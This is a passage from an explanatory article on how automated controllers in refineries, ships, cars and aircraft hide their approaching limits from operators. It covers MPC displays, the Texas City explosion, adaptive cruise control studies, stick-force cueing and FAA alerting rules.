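Greg Jamieson and Stephanie Guerlain studied how refinery operators work with these controllers. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) reports a cognitive task analysis, which is a study of what people need to know and decide in order to do a job. The analysis found that the existing displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor, diagnose or control the MPC. *Human-Automation Interaction Strategies* (Guerlain, 2002), a short paper on automation in general, names three things that supervisors have trouble determining: the state of the automation, the state of the process it controls, and how a change to either would affect performance.

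Guerlain and colleagues highlighted the problem of the steam limit in the example. Operators and engineers sometimes tighten a variable's limits, which they call *clamping*, because an instrument is faulty or local conditions require it. The reason may last for days or weeks, and by the time it has gone, people may have forgotten the clamp. Each forgotten clamp can take away one of the controller's free handles. The operator then sees the feed fall from 6 to 4 with no fault anywhere, and can easily conclude that the controller is behaving strangely.

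Nearly two decades later, staff at the Burnaby refinery told Elnawawi that wrong clamps and instrument faults were everyday problems, much more frequent than errors in the model. He works through an invented system with three adjustable inputs and four controlled outputs, in which one output drops from its usual limit. Finding the cause takes a check of all seven variables, which leads through two of the inputs to the third, clamped at its lower limit. The full Burnaby controller has more than 400 curves that might need checking. Operators who know the process well would skip many of them, but the cause can still be several steps away from the symptom.

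Guerlain and colleagues responded with the MPC Elucidator, a display for the operators of such controllers. Its design followed two principles. The first, *representation aiding*, means drawing the relevant limits and relationships so that people can see them with little mental effort. For example, plotting a value between its two limits spares the operator from comparing three numbers in a table. The second, *workspace management*, concerns the work of moving between windows and entering commands.

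They conclude that good interface design can make advanced automation much simpler to operate and easier to understand. That is plausible, but their paper is a design case study, so it cannot establish how much sooner an operator would find a forgotten clamp. A controlled comparison with the old tables could measure that difference. According to Elnawawi, the designers consulted users extensively and acknowledged limits to their approach, including that a single picture may not be able to show so many relationships. His industry contacts told him that plants had not adopted the product as widely as expected. Elnawawi and colleagues see the same problems in many current packages.

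Their own proposal uses *partial pivoting*, a calculation that engineers in industry already use. It rearranges the table of gains to show what happens while the present limits are in force. In the example with the clamped steam, it would show that loosening the clamp by 1 unit restores 2 units of feed, until the pressure drop reaches its limit. The original table has no entry for steam's effect on feed, because both are handles. With the rearranged table, an operator could go straight to the limit that matters, if the gains are right.

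Operators are sometimes right to distrust an unexpected move by the controller. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off*, the controller may be doing the right thing, in which case the issue is training, or it may have the wrong priorities. The article recommends that designers meet with several shift operators to ask which limits they watch and how they relieve those limits.

### Texas City, 2005

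All of this assumes the measurements are right. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a distillation tower after maintenance at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, filled it with flammable liquid until it overflowed. The resulting explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's summary, *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* (2007).

The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level instrument covered only a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet. The figures in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) imply that a reading of 0% meant 4 feet and 100% meant 9 feet. The board later calculated the real levels from the amounts of liquid that had gone in and out:

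| Time | Reading | Level the reading implied | Real level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift, end of filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

At the end of the night filling, the instrument read close to its maximum while the liquid was more than 4 feet above the instrument's range, which looks like ordinary sensor saturation. Worse, the reading then fell steadily through plausible values while the tower filled. The board attributes the false readings to incorrect calibration. Some level instruments infer the level from the upward push of the liquid on a float. Once the liquid covers the float, further filling does not increase the push, but heating makes the liquid less dense, so the reading falls. This effect would fit the falling reading that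 morning, when the operators were lighting burners.

The day-shift operator at the control board believed the reading because he expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. One high-level alarm had sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at 7.9 feet but never did, which seemed to confirm that the level was fine. The operators did not know where that alarm was set, so they had little chance of noticing that it had failed to sound when it should have.

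The tower's level had risen above the instrument's range in 15 of the last 19 startups, and in eight of them it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators feared that too low a level would interrupt the flow to the furnace and damage it, so they kept the tower fuller than the 50% in the written procedure and often controlled the outlet valve by hand.

The false reading alone need not have caused the overflow. The procedure called for the outlet valve to be in automatic with a target of 50%. Every reading in the table is well above that, so an automatic controller would have been opening the valve all morning, even with the faulty sensor. The operator had closed the valve because he understood that he should not send the heavy product to storage, and the sensor hid the result.

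Two flow meters could have revealed that the tower was filling, since liquid was going in and almost none was coming out. But the outflow meter still showed 4,300 barrels a day with the valve at 0%. Over three hours, that false flow would account for only about 25 feet of liquid in the tower, while the level actually rose by about 145 feet, so even a rough calculation with the wrong figure should have shown the rise. The procedure did not require this calculation, and the board found that the display did not make the imbalance clear enough.

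Better displays would probably have helped that morning, but the board mainly faults BP's organisation. People had reported the level instrument as faulty before the startup, but supervisors postponed the repair and refinery staff started the tower anyway. A supervisor had also stopped the checks of critical alarms because there was not enough time.

### Calculating the next failure on a ship

The indications described so far depend on the present state of a controller or sensor, but ships with *dynamic positioning* also have an alarm for something that has not happened yet. These ships, such as those that drill for oil or support divers, hold their position with computer-controlled thrusters instead of anchors. If a ship drifts off, it can break the connection to a well or drag a diver along. Because of masking, the position display is a poor guide to how hard the thrusters are working.

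The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, asked for a *consequence analysis* in its 1994 guidelines for vessels with dynamic positioning, and kept it in the 2017 revision. It applies to the two higher equipment classes, whose ships have to stay in position after a single failure. While the ship is working, the control system repeatedly checks whether the thrusters that would remain after the worst single failure could produce the force and turning moment that the thrusters are producing now. If they could not, it raises an alarm.

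A ship might have four thrusters of 250 kilonewtons (kN) each, two on each of two electrical switchboards. The worst failure is the loss of a switchboard, which would leave 500 of the 1,000 kN. (This ignores the turning moment, which a real system must also check.) In a wind that pushes with 400 kN, the ship uses 40% of its thrust and would use 80% after the failure, so there is no alarm. At 520 kN the alarm sounds, although the ship is exactly on station and has almost half its thrust in reserve. The crew can then stop work and bring the divers up while everything still works.

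An alarm at a fixed 50% of effort would do the same on this ship, but not on one with three switchboards, where the worst failure might remove only a third of the thrust. Consequence analysis derives the threshold from the ship's design. It also shows the crew what will happen next if something else goes wrong, which the "USE MAN PITCH TRIM" message on the Airbus at Perpignan did not.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of its model. If marine growth has reduced a thruster to 80% of its rated force and the model still assumes 100%, the computed reserve is too large. Someone also has to define the worst failure in advance. If all four thrusters depend on the same cooling pump and nobody has noticed, the analysis will keep testing the loss of two and find no problem. The calculation also balances only steady forces, so it does not show how far the ship would drift while the remaining thrusters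 speed up.

The analysis also uses the present weather. The force of the wind grows with the square of its speed, so if the 400 kN all came from a 25-knot wind, 28 knots would bring it to just over 500 kN. A rise of three knots would therefore take the ship from having no alarm to being unable to survive its worst failure, and the crew may need hours to finish what they are doing. The guidelines therefore call for a further function for operations that take a long time to stop safely. It simulates the remaining thrust and power against a weather trend, which the operator has to enter by hand.

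## Ways of showing a limit: messages, margin displays and forces

The alarm from a ship's consequence analysis sounds while every thruster still has force in reserve. The Challenger's cautions appeared only after the automatic trim had stopped working. Both are messages. Designers can also display the control margin continuously, apply a force or vibration to the control a person is holding, or let the machine's behaviour change noticeably as it nears its limit.

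### Four forms

In the earlier heading example, an autopilot takes 100 seconds to use up its control authority while the heading stays within 0.1° of its target.

| Form | What the supervisor learns | Attention it takes | Earliest notice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Effort has passed a set level | None until it appears, then reading and interpretation | 100 s if set at the limit, 80 s if set at 80% of authority |
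| Continuous margin display | How much authority is left and how fast it is shrinking | Repeated glances, most of them uneventful | Within the first half-minute, for someone who looks |
| Force or vibration in the control | The limit is near, and often in which direction | No glances, but a hand on the control | As early as a display, if the force grows with effort |
| Change in behaviour | The machine is doing its job differently or less well | Only what the person already gives to the task | After 100 s with an integral term, about 60 s without |

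Each form has a weakness that the table leaves out. A message set to appear earlier also appears more often when no action is needed. People can feel a force while looking elsewhere, but they can't tell from the force alone what is causing it. The first officer at Nagoya pushed against a heavy control wheel without working out that the stabilizer was making it heavy. A controller that shows a limit by changing its behaviour usually holds its target less accurately, even though people bought it to hold that target accurately.

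A margin display must calculate the aircraft's limits as they change with speed, ice and damage. *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness* describes one way to do this. Software estimates the aircraft's aerodynamics from noisy sensor measurements, computes which steady flight conditions the aircraft can still hold, and then works out how far it can safely manoeuvre beyond them. The primary flight display shows the resulting limits on three scales. Airline crews flew difficult approaches and landings with this display in a full-motion simulator at NASA.

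### A cruise control with its braking limit on display

The most direct test of a margin display is in cars. *Adaptive cruise control* (ACC) holds a set speed and slows down when needed to keep a chosen gap behind the car ahead. Manufacturers usually let it use only part of the car's braking power, so if the car ahead brakes hard, ACC can reach a limit state while the driver could still brake much harder with the pedal.

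Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, designed a display for this limit and tested it in a driving simulator. They used *ecological interface design*, a method from process control in which the designer works out what constrains the task and draws those constraints so that people can see them directly. The display combines three quantities:

$$\text{time headway} = \frac{d}{v}, \qquad \text{time to collision} = \frac{d}{v - v_L}, \qquad \text{closing speed} = v - v_L$$

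Here *d* is the distance to the car ahead, *v* the driver's own speed and *v_L* the speed of the car ahead. Two cars travelling at 25 m/s, 37.5 metres apart, have a headway of 1.5 seconds and will never collide while their speeds stay equal. If the front car slows to 20 m/s and the gap shrinks to 35 metres, a driver who judged only the gap would see little change, and the headway is still 1.4 seconds. But the cars are now closing at 5 m/s and would collide in 7 seconds.

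The display combines these quantities into one yellow shape. The shape sinks as the headway falls, grows taller as a collision gets nearer, and widens as the closing speed rises, so it looms when the situation is dangerous. It is a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver is catching up or matching the other car's speed, and a trapezoid when the other car is pulling away. When the shape grows past the dashed lines that mark the limits, the ACC has reached its maximum braking of 0.28 g, about a third of the car's full braking capacity.

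This display shows the traffic situation that uses up the available braking, rather than the braking itself. In a car whose limit applies to braking force, holding speed on a long descent might take 0.1 g. That would leave 0.18 g for responding to traffic, but the fixed lines would not move. The difference matters little on level roads.

Seppelt and Lee recruited 24 drivers aged 25 to 40 and gave half of them the display. Each driver made four 20-minute trips, two by hand and two with an ACC that they could switch on and off. The simulated ACC used the parameters of a 2004 Mercedes-Benz. The researchers asked drivers to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds, paid them a small bonus for doing so, and had them answer spoken questions about restaurants while they drove.

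The trips with ACC contained two types of failure. Heavy traffic caused saturation, because the car ahead braked for up to a second at 0.75 to 0.91 g, roughly three times the ACC's braking limit. Rain caused a sensor failure, in which the radar lost the car ahead for up to about five seconds and the ACC accelerated towards 55 mph as if the road were clear. The display's colour faded as the rain got heavier, and its shape froze whenever the radar lost the car ahead. Each trip could include 44 failures, from barely noticeable to clearly threatening, though they occurred only while the ACC was on.

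### What the display changed

In traffic, drivers without the display took longer to brake as the failures became more severe. Drivers with the display braked sooner and more often, and the time they took to brake changed little with severity. They usually braked while the headway was still close to 1.5 seconds. They had no collisions, while the group without the display had five.

The display gave no benefit in rain. Most drivers distrusted the ACC in rain and switched it off, so they experienced few failures and made only 46 brake responses in total. Seppelt and Lee also blame their design, because the fading colour made it harder to see that the shape had frozen. A sensor failure is also harder to show, because the display depends on the same radar.

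The display affected reliance less than the braking results suggest. Drivers in both groups used the ACC less as failures got worse, and they were slow to return to it when conditions improved. Outside the failures, they had it engaged about two-thirds of the time with or without the display. Seppelt and Lee then sorted the 163 times a driver took over from the ACC by how close and how fast the car ahead was. In one group of 11 takeovers, drivers in traffic acted before the worst braking, and nine of these takeovers were by drivers with the display. But across all takeovers in traffic, 15 of 49 were safe with the display and 9 of 40 without it, a small difference.

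The collision result is also less certain than the paper's reported statistical significance (p = 0.025) suggests. An exact test on the five collisions, which all fell in one group, gives p = 0.06, and one careless driver could have caused several of them. The faster and more consistent braking is better evidence because it was measured over many more responses.

Seppelt and Lee conclude that informing drivers may work better than warning them. Their experiment cannot show this, because the comparison group had no warning. The drivers also met far more failures than they would on a real road and knew the exact headway the ACC was supposed to keep, which gave them reason to watch for deviations. The researchers point out that these conditions could make the display look less useful than it is. Drivers who see a failure once a year become less watchful and might need the display more.

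In the rain trips, drivers with the display answered the restaurant questions faster, in 2.9 seconds against 4.1, with no loss of accuracy. This is evidence against the common objection that continuous displays distract drivers. The difference in traffic was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance. The display also made headways more consistent when people drove by hand, which suggests that it helped with driving itself as well as with watching the automation.

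### A warning, and the braking a driver can feel

John Lee also tested messages at a similar limit, with McGehee and other colleagues, in a US road-safety study, *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies* (2008). Sixty drivers used a moving simulator that let them feel the car slow down. Forty-eight of them had an ACC that could brake at up to 0.25 g. These drivers all got a warning icon, and each group of 12 also got a tone, a vibrating seat, a brief pulse of the brakes, or all three. The other 12 drivers had no ACC but got the icon and tone.

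Each 35-minute drive included two events too severe for the ACC. In one, the car ahead braked at 0.7 g for 2.25 seconds, slowing by about 15 m/s, while the ACC could slow the driver's car by only about 5 m/s. In the other, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a much slower car. To make sure that drivers were not just watching the road, the researchers triggered each event when the driver pressed a button to start counting how often the number 4 appeared on a screen.

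Drivers with ACC coped with the severe events as well as drivers without it, and the type of warning made no significant difference to how close they came to a collision. Only four crashes occurred in the experiment, spread across the groups. The one clear effect of warning type was that drivers who got the tone, vibration and brake pulse together braked later than those who got just the tone and icon. This may be because people need a moment to interpret several sensations at once.

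These results look much better than those of earlier studies. In one that Lee and colleagues cite, about a third of drivers failed to take control successfully after an ACC fault. Part of the reason may be that the earlier faults came without a warning. But here the ACC's braking also gave drivers a cue, which they felt before any tone or icon appeared. The braking began about 0.3 seconds after each event started, roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the warning.

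The reaction times fit this explanation. Drivers braked 0.58 seconds after the warning when a slow car was revealed, and 1.23 seconds after it when the car ahead braked. But the warning about the slow car came a full second later in the event, and many drivers had probably begun to react before it. Measured from the start of the event, drivers braked after about 2.3 seconds when the slow car was revealed and 1.9 seconds when the car ahead braked.

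This is the fourth form, a change in behaviour that the driver notices without looking at anything. Its advantage over a message is that it starts as soon as the controller does. But drivers can learn little from it about how much braking is left, since this ACC braked at about 0.25 g in both the moderate events, which it could handle, and the severe ones, which it couldn't. Drivers could distinguish the two only by the gap or the warning. Lee and colleagues suggest that simulators without motion, like the one Seppelt and Lee used, may exaggerate how hard it is for drivers to take over.

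The study can't show how much the warning added, because no group drove with ACC but without a warning. Lee and colleagues left that group out because industry standards already call for a warning when a situation needs more braking than the ACC can apply. They also triggered one warning when there was nothing to brake for. More than half of the drivers pressed the brake anyway, and the type of warning made no difference here either.

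Experienced users also seem to respond to such warnings. Moeckli, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements*, tested people who already owned cars with ACC. All but one responded to the alerts when a critical event exceeded the system's limits, but only two understood that the ACC in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. An alert at the limit can get drivers to brake even if they don't know where the limit is, but the system can't warn them about a car it doesn't detect.

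### A status display that drivers hardly needed

Showing drivers what the ACC's sensor is doing might fill that gap. The Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA's) *Driver Acceptance of Connected, Automation-Assisted Cruise Control* (2018) describes a simulator test of three displays with 96 drivers. The first showed only whether cruise control was on. The second added a green "TRACKING" label that changed to a red "NO TRACK" when the radar lost the car ahead. The third also showed a video of the road with a green box around the tracked car.

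The drivers followed a single car along a winding road for about 23 minutes. The radar lost that car more than 40 times on average, mostly on curves. Half the drivers had an ordinary ACC, which sped up quickly when this happened. The other half had an ACC that simulated radio contact with the car ahead and reacted more gently.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more information did not make people trust or use the system more. It also did not change how much mental effort they reported. The ACC's behavior clearly affected both trust and how often people took over. Drivers trusted the ordinary version less than the gentler one and braked to disengage it more often, an average of 2.0 times compared with 0.7.

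The test conditions limited how much difference the displays could make. FHWA had told the drivers to keep cruise control on whenever possible, and they did so about 98% of the time. The drivers had also heard beforehand that the system could lose the car ahead on hills and curves and would then speed up. With only one other car on the road, the video added almost nothing to the label. When the system did lose its target, the car accelerated from about 50 towards 55 mph, which drivers could feel and easily correct.

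The result is even weaker evidence about braking limits, which the display didn't show. "NO TRACK" appears only when tracking is lost, with no earlier warning, so it is closer to a mode label than to a margin display. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers*, a study of cruise control for stop-and-go traffic, makes a similar distinction among its three displays. All three support awareness of the mode, but only one, which resembles a radar screen, also shows where other vehicles are and to some extent how the situation is changing.

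FHWA's eye-tracking data are more useful for assessing distraction. Drivers with the second and third displays looked at them about 2% of the time, and no glance lasted longer than 0.73 seconds. They looked more often when the gap was closing or already short than when it was steady. Drivers seem to have checked the label mainly when the car did something that needed explaining. If people use status displays this way, a limit that the controller masks completely will not prompt them to look.

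### A force that brings back the feel of the actuator

A force in the control lets the operator feel a limit without looking at a display. The most developed work on this concerns pilots who fly *fly-by-wire* aircraft by hand, using a stick that sends electrical commands to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. These pilots are part of the control loop rather than just supervising it, but the limit can be as hidden from them as from a supervisor.

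Rate limiting occurs when an aircraft's actuators cannot move its control surfaces as fast as the pilot commands. Suppose a pilot moves the stick to deflect the ailerons by 15° in a quarter of a second. This requires 60° per second, but the actuators can manage only 30, so the ailerons reach just 7.5° in that time. The aircraft rolls less than the pilot expects, so the pilot moves the stick further. The full response then arrives late and overshoots. The pilot reverses the stick, and the ailerons lag again. The resulting swings, which can grow until the pilot loses control, are called a *pilot-induced oscillation*, although the aircraft causes them as much as the pilot does.

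In some older aircraft, a pilot who moved the stick faster than the hydraulic actuator could follow pushed the actuator's valve to the end of its travel and felt the resistance through the stick. Fly-by-wire removes the mechanical link between stick and valve. *Use of Active Inceptor Cueing to Mitigate Pilot-Vehicle System Loss of Control* (Klyde, Liang and colleagues, 2012) describes the *Smart-Cue*, which restores that feeling with a motor in the stick.

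An alert whenever the actuator reached its maximum speed would have been simpler. Klyde and colleagues rejected it because aircraft routinely operate at or near a rate limit without any danger, so pilots would soon learn to ignore it. Their system instead compares the actual surface position *δ* with the position the surface would have without the limit:

$$\delta_{\text{error}} = \delta_{\text{ideal}} - \delta$$

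In the aileron example, this error reaches 7.5° after a quarter of a second. Reaching the limit briefly produces only a small error, and the pilot feels nothing while the error is below a set threshold. Above that threshold, the force grows with the error, first alerting the pilot and then making it physically harder to demand more than the surfaces can deliver.

Finding the right kind of force took several attempts. A force like a stiffer spring helped in pitch, but in roll it made the stick wobble in the pilot's hand two to three times a second. A friction force, which acts only while the stick is moving, removed the wobble. Pilots preferred the two forces combined. Adding damping made no significant difference.

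### Why the cue alone fell short

The Smart-Cue first flew in a Learjet that Calspan, a flight-research company, had modified to behave like other aircraft. It worked well in cruise, but a harder test was a landing in which the pilot starts to one side of the runway and must move across to the centreline just before touching down. The pilot appreciated being able to feel how far the stick could safely move, but the researchers could not find a force level that let him make the necessary corrections without fighting the stick.

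The discussion after the flight led to the *Smart-Gain*, which reduces the pilot's command before it reaches the surfaces. It uses the same error as the Smart-Cue, so it acts only when the surfaces fall behind. An earlier filter on the space shuttle had reduced the pilot's commands according to how rapidly the pilot moved the stick back and forth, whether or not the aircraft was having trouble following them.

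Five test pilots evaluated the combination in late 2006 and early 2007, and two more served as safety pilots. Klyde and colleagues report three comparisons flown by one of the test pilots, a former fighter pilot who made strong, fast corrections. Handling ratings run from 1 (best) to 10, and oscillation ratings from 1 (none) to 6.

| Task | Maximum surface speed | Without help: handling / oscillation | With cue and gain: handling / oscillation |
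|---|---|---|---|
| Following a moving pitch target | 10°/s | 8 / 4, safety pilot took over | 4 / 2 |
| Rolling to set bank angles | 30°/s | 8 / 4 | 4 / 2 |
| Landing from an offset | 30°/s | 10 / 5, safety pilot took over | 4 / 2 |

These are large improvements in real flights. But the researchers chose the examples to emphasise the effect, and Systems Technology, Inc., where Klyde and Liang worked, developed the system. The table also doesn't show the effects of the force and the gain separately. Klyde and colleagues say that the gain made the clear difference in approach and landing, but that the force was also needed to make the first correction smooth and to prevent oscillations in the last correction.

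So the part that changed the command helped more in the hardest task than the part that informed the pilot. This makes sense for a problem that develops within a second or two, when a pilot has little time to interpret anything. However, the aircraft also responds less to the same stick movement just when the pilot is asking for more. Without an accompanying force, the pilot might not understand why, and the reduced response would become a new hidden limit in place of the original one.

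### The same idea with an adaptive controller

Klyde and colleagues then applied the idea to an *adaptive controller*, which changes its own parameters during operation to maintain performance as the machine changes, for example after damage. NASA flight tests had shown that these controllers can also set off oscillations with the pilot. *Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* explains that this is to be expected because the pilot also adapts to the aircraft, so two adaptive controllers are acting on it at once.

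The Smart-Cue's error signal does not suit this case because, after a failure, the adaptive controller deliberately moves the elevator differently from normal, and a cue based on surface position would oppose this correction as if it were a fault. The new system, *SAFE-Cue*, therefore compares how fast the aircraft's nose is rising or falling with how fast it would do so in a healthy aircraft. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the system applies a force to the stick and reduces the pilot's command by at most 75%.

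Two test pilots tried SAFE-Cue in a simulator in 2010, flying about 80 runs between them. In one scenario, they had to follow a moving pitch target. The elevator lost a quarter of its effectiveness, its maximum speed fell from 60° to 15° per second, and its range shrank from 30° to 20° in each direction. In the examples that Klyde and colleagues show, the first pilot's handling rating improved from 7 to 3 with SAFE-Cue, and the share of time within 2° of the target rose from 51% to 79%. The second pilot's rating improved from 6 to 4, and the share rose from 67% to 88%. Both pilots had severe oscillations without SAFE-Cue and none with it.

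In these tests, the force and the gain both seem to help, though there were too few runs and pilots for the exact differences to mean much. A run with the force alone was rated 5, and a similar run with both was rated 3. With the gain alone, in a slightly milder failure, the pilot still overshot on large reversals. Adding the force reduced the overshoot, and the gain had to act much less.

*Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* (Klyde, Lampton and colleagues, 2017) reports flight tests of SAFE-Cue in which three test pilots each flew two sorties in the Calspan Learjet with simulated failures. Systems Technology, Inc.'s *Flight Test Evaluations of SAFE-Cue* calls the evaluation successful and says that the pilots came from NASA, Calspan and Boeing. The test pilots' suggestions then led to an added visual display, which *Preliminary Evaluation of the SAFE-Cue Warning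 Display for Loss of Control Mitigation* evaluates. This fits a general weakness of forces, since a pilot can't tell from the force alone why the stick has become heavier.

With SAFE-Cue, damage stays masked while the adaptive controller fully compensates for it, because the error signal stays near zero. The force begins only when the compensation starts to fall short.

### What a margin display costs

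A display of the remaining control authority would also inform the pilot before the adaptive controller reaches its limit. Trujillo and Gregory (2013), in *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting*, tested such a display with pilots flying an aircraft with an adaptive controller. The display showed what percentage of the available safe flight envelope the current manoeuvre was using. The researchers also varied how long the controller took to adapt.

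The controller helped most when it took three seconds to adapt. It reduced the pilots' errors and workload and improved their ratings of how controllable the aircraft was. The display increased altitude errors and mental demand and slightly lowered the controllability ratings, though these effects were smaller than those of the adaptation time.

Trujillo and Gregory acknowledge that the display took some of the pilots' mental resources, but reply that better awareness of the aircraft's situation may outweigh this. The argument is reasonable, because a margin display is meant for the rare flight on which the margin runs out, and a test of how accurately pilots hold altitude mostly measures the display's drawbacks on other flights. A small altitude error would be acceptable if the display prevented a repeat of Flight 006.

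The display's drawbacks have been measured, but its benefit is only a possibility. To compare them, researchers would need to have pilots fly with and without the display until the margin nearly ran out, and record whether those with the display changed their plans sooner. Higher mental demand could also reduce the benefit, because the pilots who most need to know the margin are already busy dealing with a failure.

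Seppelt and Lee's drivers, by contrast, had more capacity for a second task when they used a continuous display. One likely reason is that it showed the quantities they were trying to control. A driver who used it to keep a steady gap saw the braking limit on the same shape, without a separate glance. A percentage of the flight envelope doesn't help a pilot hold an altitude, so it is one more thing to read. The two experiments can't prove this explanation because they differ in too many other ways, including the vehicle, the people and the task.

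In *Pilot Preferences on Displayed Aircraft Control Variables*, Trujillo and Gregory (2013) studied how pilots want to be informed of the manoeuvre authority they have left, both before and after a failure. They then worked on the envelope display by Ackerman and colleagues, which adds its limits to scales that pilots already read.

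## When to warn and when to hand over

The designer of an alert has to choose when it sounds. Timing matters even more for an automatic handover, in which the controller switches itself off, because the supervisor then loses the controller's correction too.

Since 26 September 2024, section 25.671(e) of the US airworthiness code has required new designs of airliners and large business jets to indicate to the crew when "the primary control means is near the limit of control authority". Paragraph (f) requires an alert when the flight control system enters a mode that significantly changes or degrades the aircraft's normal handling. Both paragraphs come from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a wider revision of the safety rules for aircraft systems. They apply to manufacturers seeking certification, so they do not by themselves require changes to airliners already in service.

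### Where the rule came from

The FAA had for years set similar requirements for individual aircraft types through *special conditions*, which cover design features that the general rules did not foresee, in this case fly-by-wire.

On the Airbus A380, moving the sidestick left or right commands a rate of roll, and the computers work out how far to move the control surfaces. An aircraft flying straight in a steady sideslip needs a constant roll correction. In an older aircraft the pilot provides it by holding the wheel over, but the A380's stick needs no force. A fly-by-wire system can therefore hide a growing load even from a pilot who is flying by hand.

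The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the A380 point out that bad weather or a failed engine can push a control surface to nearly full deflection without the pilot knowing. The crew or autopilot might then continue flying in a way that leads to loss of control. The FAA described the A380's conditions as identical or nearly identical to those for the A340 or earlier models, so the concern probably predates the A380.

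The wording changed from one aircraft to the next:

| Text | When the crew must be made aware | Allowance for nuisance alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380, 2006 | A control surface is at nearly full deflection | Designers must balance awareness against nuisance |
| Gulfstream GVI, proposed 2011 | Surfaces are so close to their limits, without a command from the crew, that safety requires a specific crew action | No new indication if existing ones would prompt that action |
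| Bombardier CSeries, 2014 | The primary control means nears the limit of control authority | The crew must be "suitably aware", which includes a balance against nuisance |
| General rule, 2024 | The primary control means is near the limit of control authority | None in the rule, only in the guidance |

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2011) for the Gulfstream has the narrowest trigger, because it calls for an alert only when the crew needs to act. This would produce few nuisance alerts, but the aircraft's systems would have to detect when a pilot needs to act, and the crew might not learn of a load that was growing but still manageable. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the CSeries is worded more simply and allows an earlier signal. The general rule keeps the CSeries trigger but drops the word "suitably".

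Europe already had the same requirement. Paragraphs (e) and (f) of *CS 25.671 General*, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) last amended in January 2020, match the US ones almost word for word. The FAA's first draft, in December 2022, required "the flight control system" to give the indication. After the Brazilian and Canadian authorities asked for the European wording, the FAA changed this to "the airplane", which it did not consider a substantive change.

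### What counts as an indication

The aircraft maker De Havilland objected to the word "indicate". It argued that pilots of aircraft without fly-by-wire feel real or simulated air loads through the controls, and that people do not normally call this an indication. It proposed "provide appropriate feedback" instead. The FAA kept its wording because its guidance already accepts tactile feedback as a way to comply.

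That guidance, which the FAA published a few days after the rule, lets manufacturers use a light, a surface position indicator or a crew alert. They can also use natural or artificial forces in the controls, or movement of the cockpit controls, if they show that these are effective. An aircraft with unpowered manual controls may need nothing extra, because the pilot can feel the limit.

How a manufacturer tests a moving control can affect whether it appears effective. Norman's examples include crews who overlooked a slowly turning wheel in plain view. A test would probably find the wheel effective if the pilot knew the wheel was being tested. A better test would keep pilots busy with something else, as Norman's informal simulator trial did.

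A surface position indicator can mislead because a surface's limit depends on the flight condition. Suppose a rudder can move 30° on the ground, but at high speed its actuator can push it only 8° against the air. At 7.5° the crew has almost no rudder control left, but a gauge scaled to 30° would show only a quarter of the travel in use. The indicator would comply only if the designers adjusted its scale for speed.

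A control surface can also reach its limit because the pilot commands it to. A rapid roll may use all the available aileron, and the FAA warns that a simple alert would go off then as well as in an emergency. For the CSeries, the FAA suggested a monitor that compares the aircraft's motion and the deflection of the surfaces with the pilot's stick input. Nothing is wrong if the stick and the ailerons are both far over and the aircraft is rolling fast, but if the ailerons are far over while the stick is centred and the aircraft is flying straight, something is pushing against the aircraft.

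The guidance on paragraph (f), which deals with modes, is similarly flexible. Some electronic flight controls have several intermediate modes, and a manufacturer may show the current one by means other than a conventional alert. The crew should also get an alert if a mode change significantly degrades the aircraft's handling by removing protections. The A320 near Perpignan displayed a message after such a change, but the crew did not act on it, so complying with paragraph (f) would not necessarily have helped them.

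### Does the rule cover the autopilot?

On Flight 006, the autopilot reached the limit of its authority while more than half of the control wheel's range was still available. If "primary control means" means the pilots' wheel and the surfaces it moves, section 25.671(e), read literally, would have required no indication at that point.

A broader reading has some support. In its reasons in both 2006 and 2011, the FAA mentioned that control by the "auto-flight system" might continue for too long. The 2024 guidance defines the flight control system broadly, to include functions that work through the flight control components. But the definition does not name autopilots. They appear in a later passage on testing electronic signals, and only if they are integrated with fly-by-wire controls.

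Whether the rule covers an autopilot's limit therefore depends on the type of aircraft. The rule should cover it in practice if the autopilot can use nearly all the travel of the control surfaces, because the surfaces would then be near their own limits too, but probably not if a weak servo or a software cap stops the autopilot much earlier.

An older rule on automatic systems does not fill this gap. The FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022), the text of section 25.672, requires that pilots get a clear warning of certain failures in these systems, but an autopilot at the limit of its authority has not failed.

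Autopilots have their own rule, section 25.1329. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), which proposed the present version, listed its subjects as performance, safety, failure protection, alerting and basic annunciation. The section requires a mode display and, after the autopilot disengages, a visual and audible warning to each pilot. It also limits how much the disengagement may disturb the flight path, with a larger disturbance allowed in rare or abnormal conditions. These provisions do not require an indication that the autopilot is close to its limit.

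The FAA's guidance on section 25.1329 comes closer. It recommends a caution or warning in conditions that could demand exceptional skill or alertness from a pilot after the autopilot disengages, such as when the aircraft is badly out of trim. The "AP HOLDING NOSE DOWN" message on the Challenger 300 is an alert of this sort. But the guidance describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule and is not binding. So US law requires an indication when the aircraft nears the limit of its control authority, but FAA guidance only recommends one when the autopilot nears its own narrower limit. Most of the limits reached without warning in the accident record were autopilot limits.

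### How often an alert would be right

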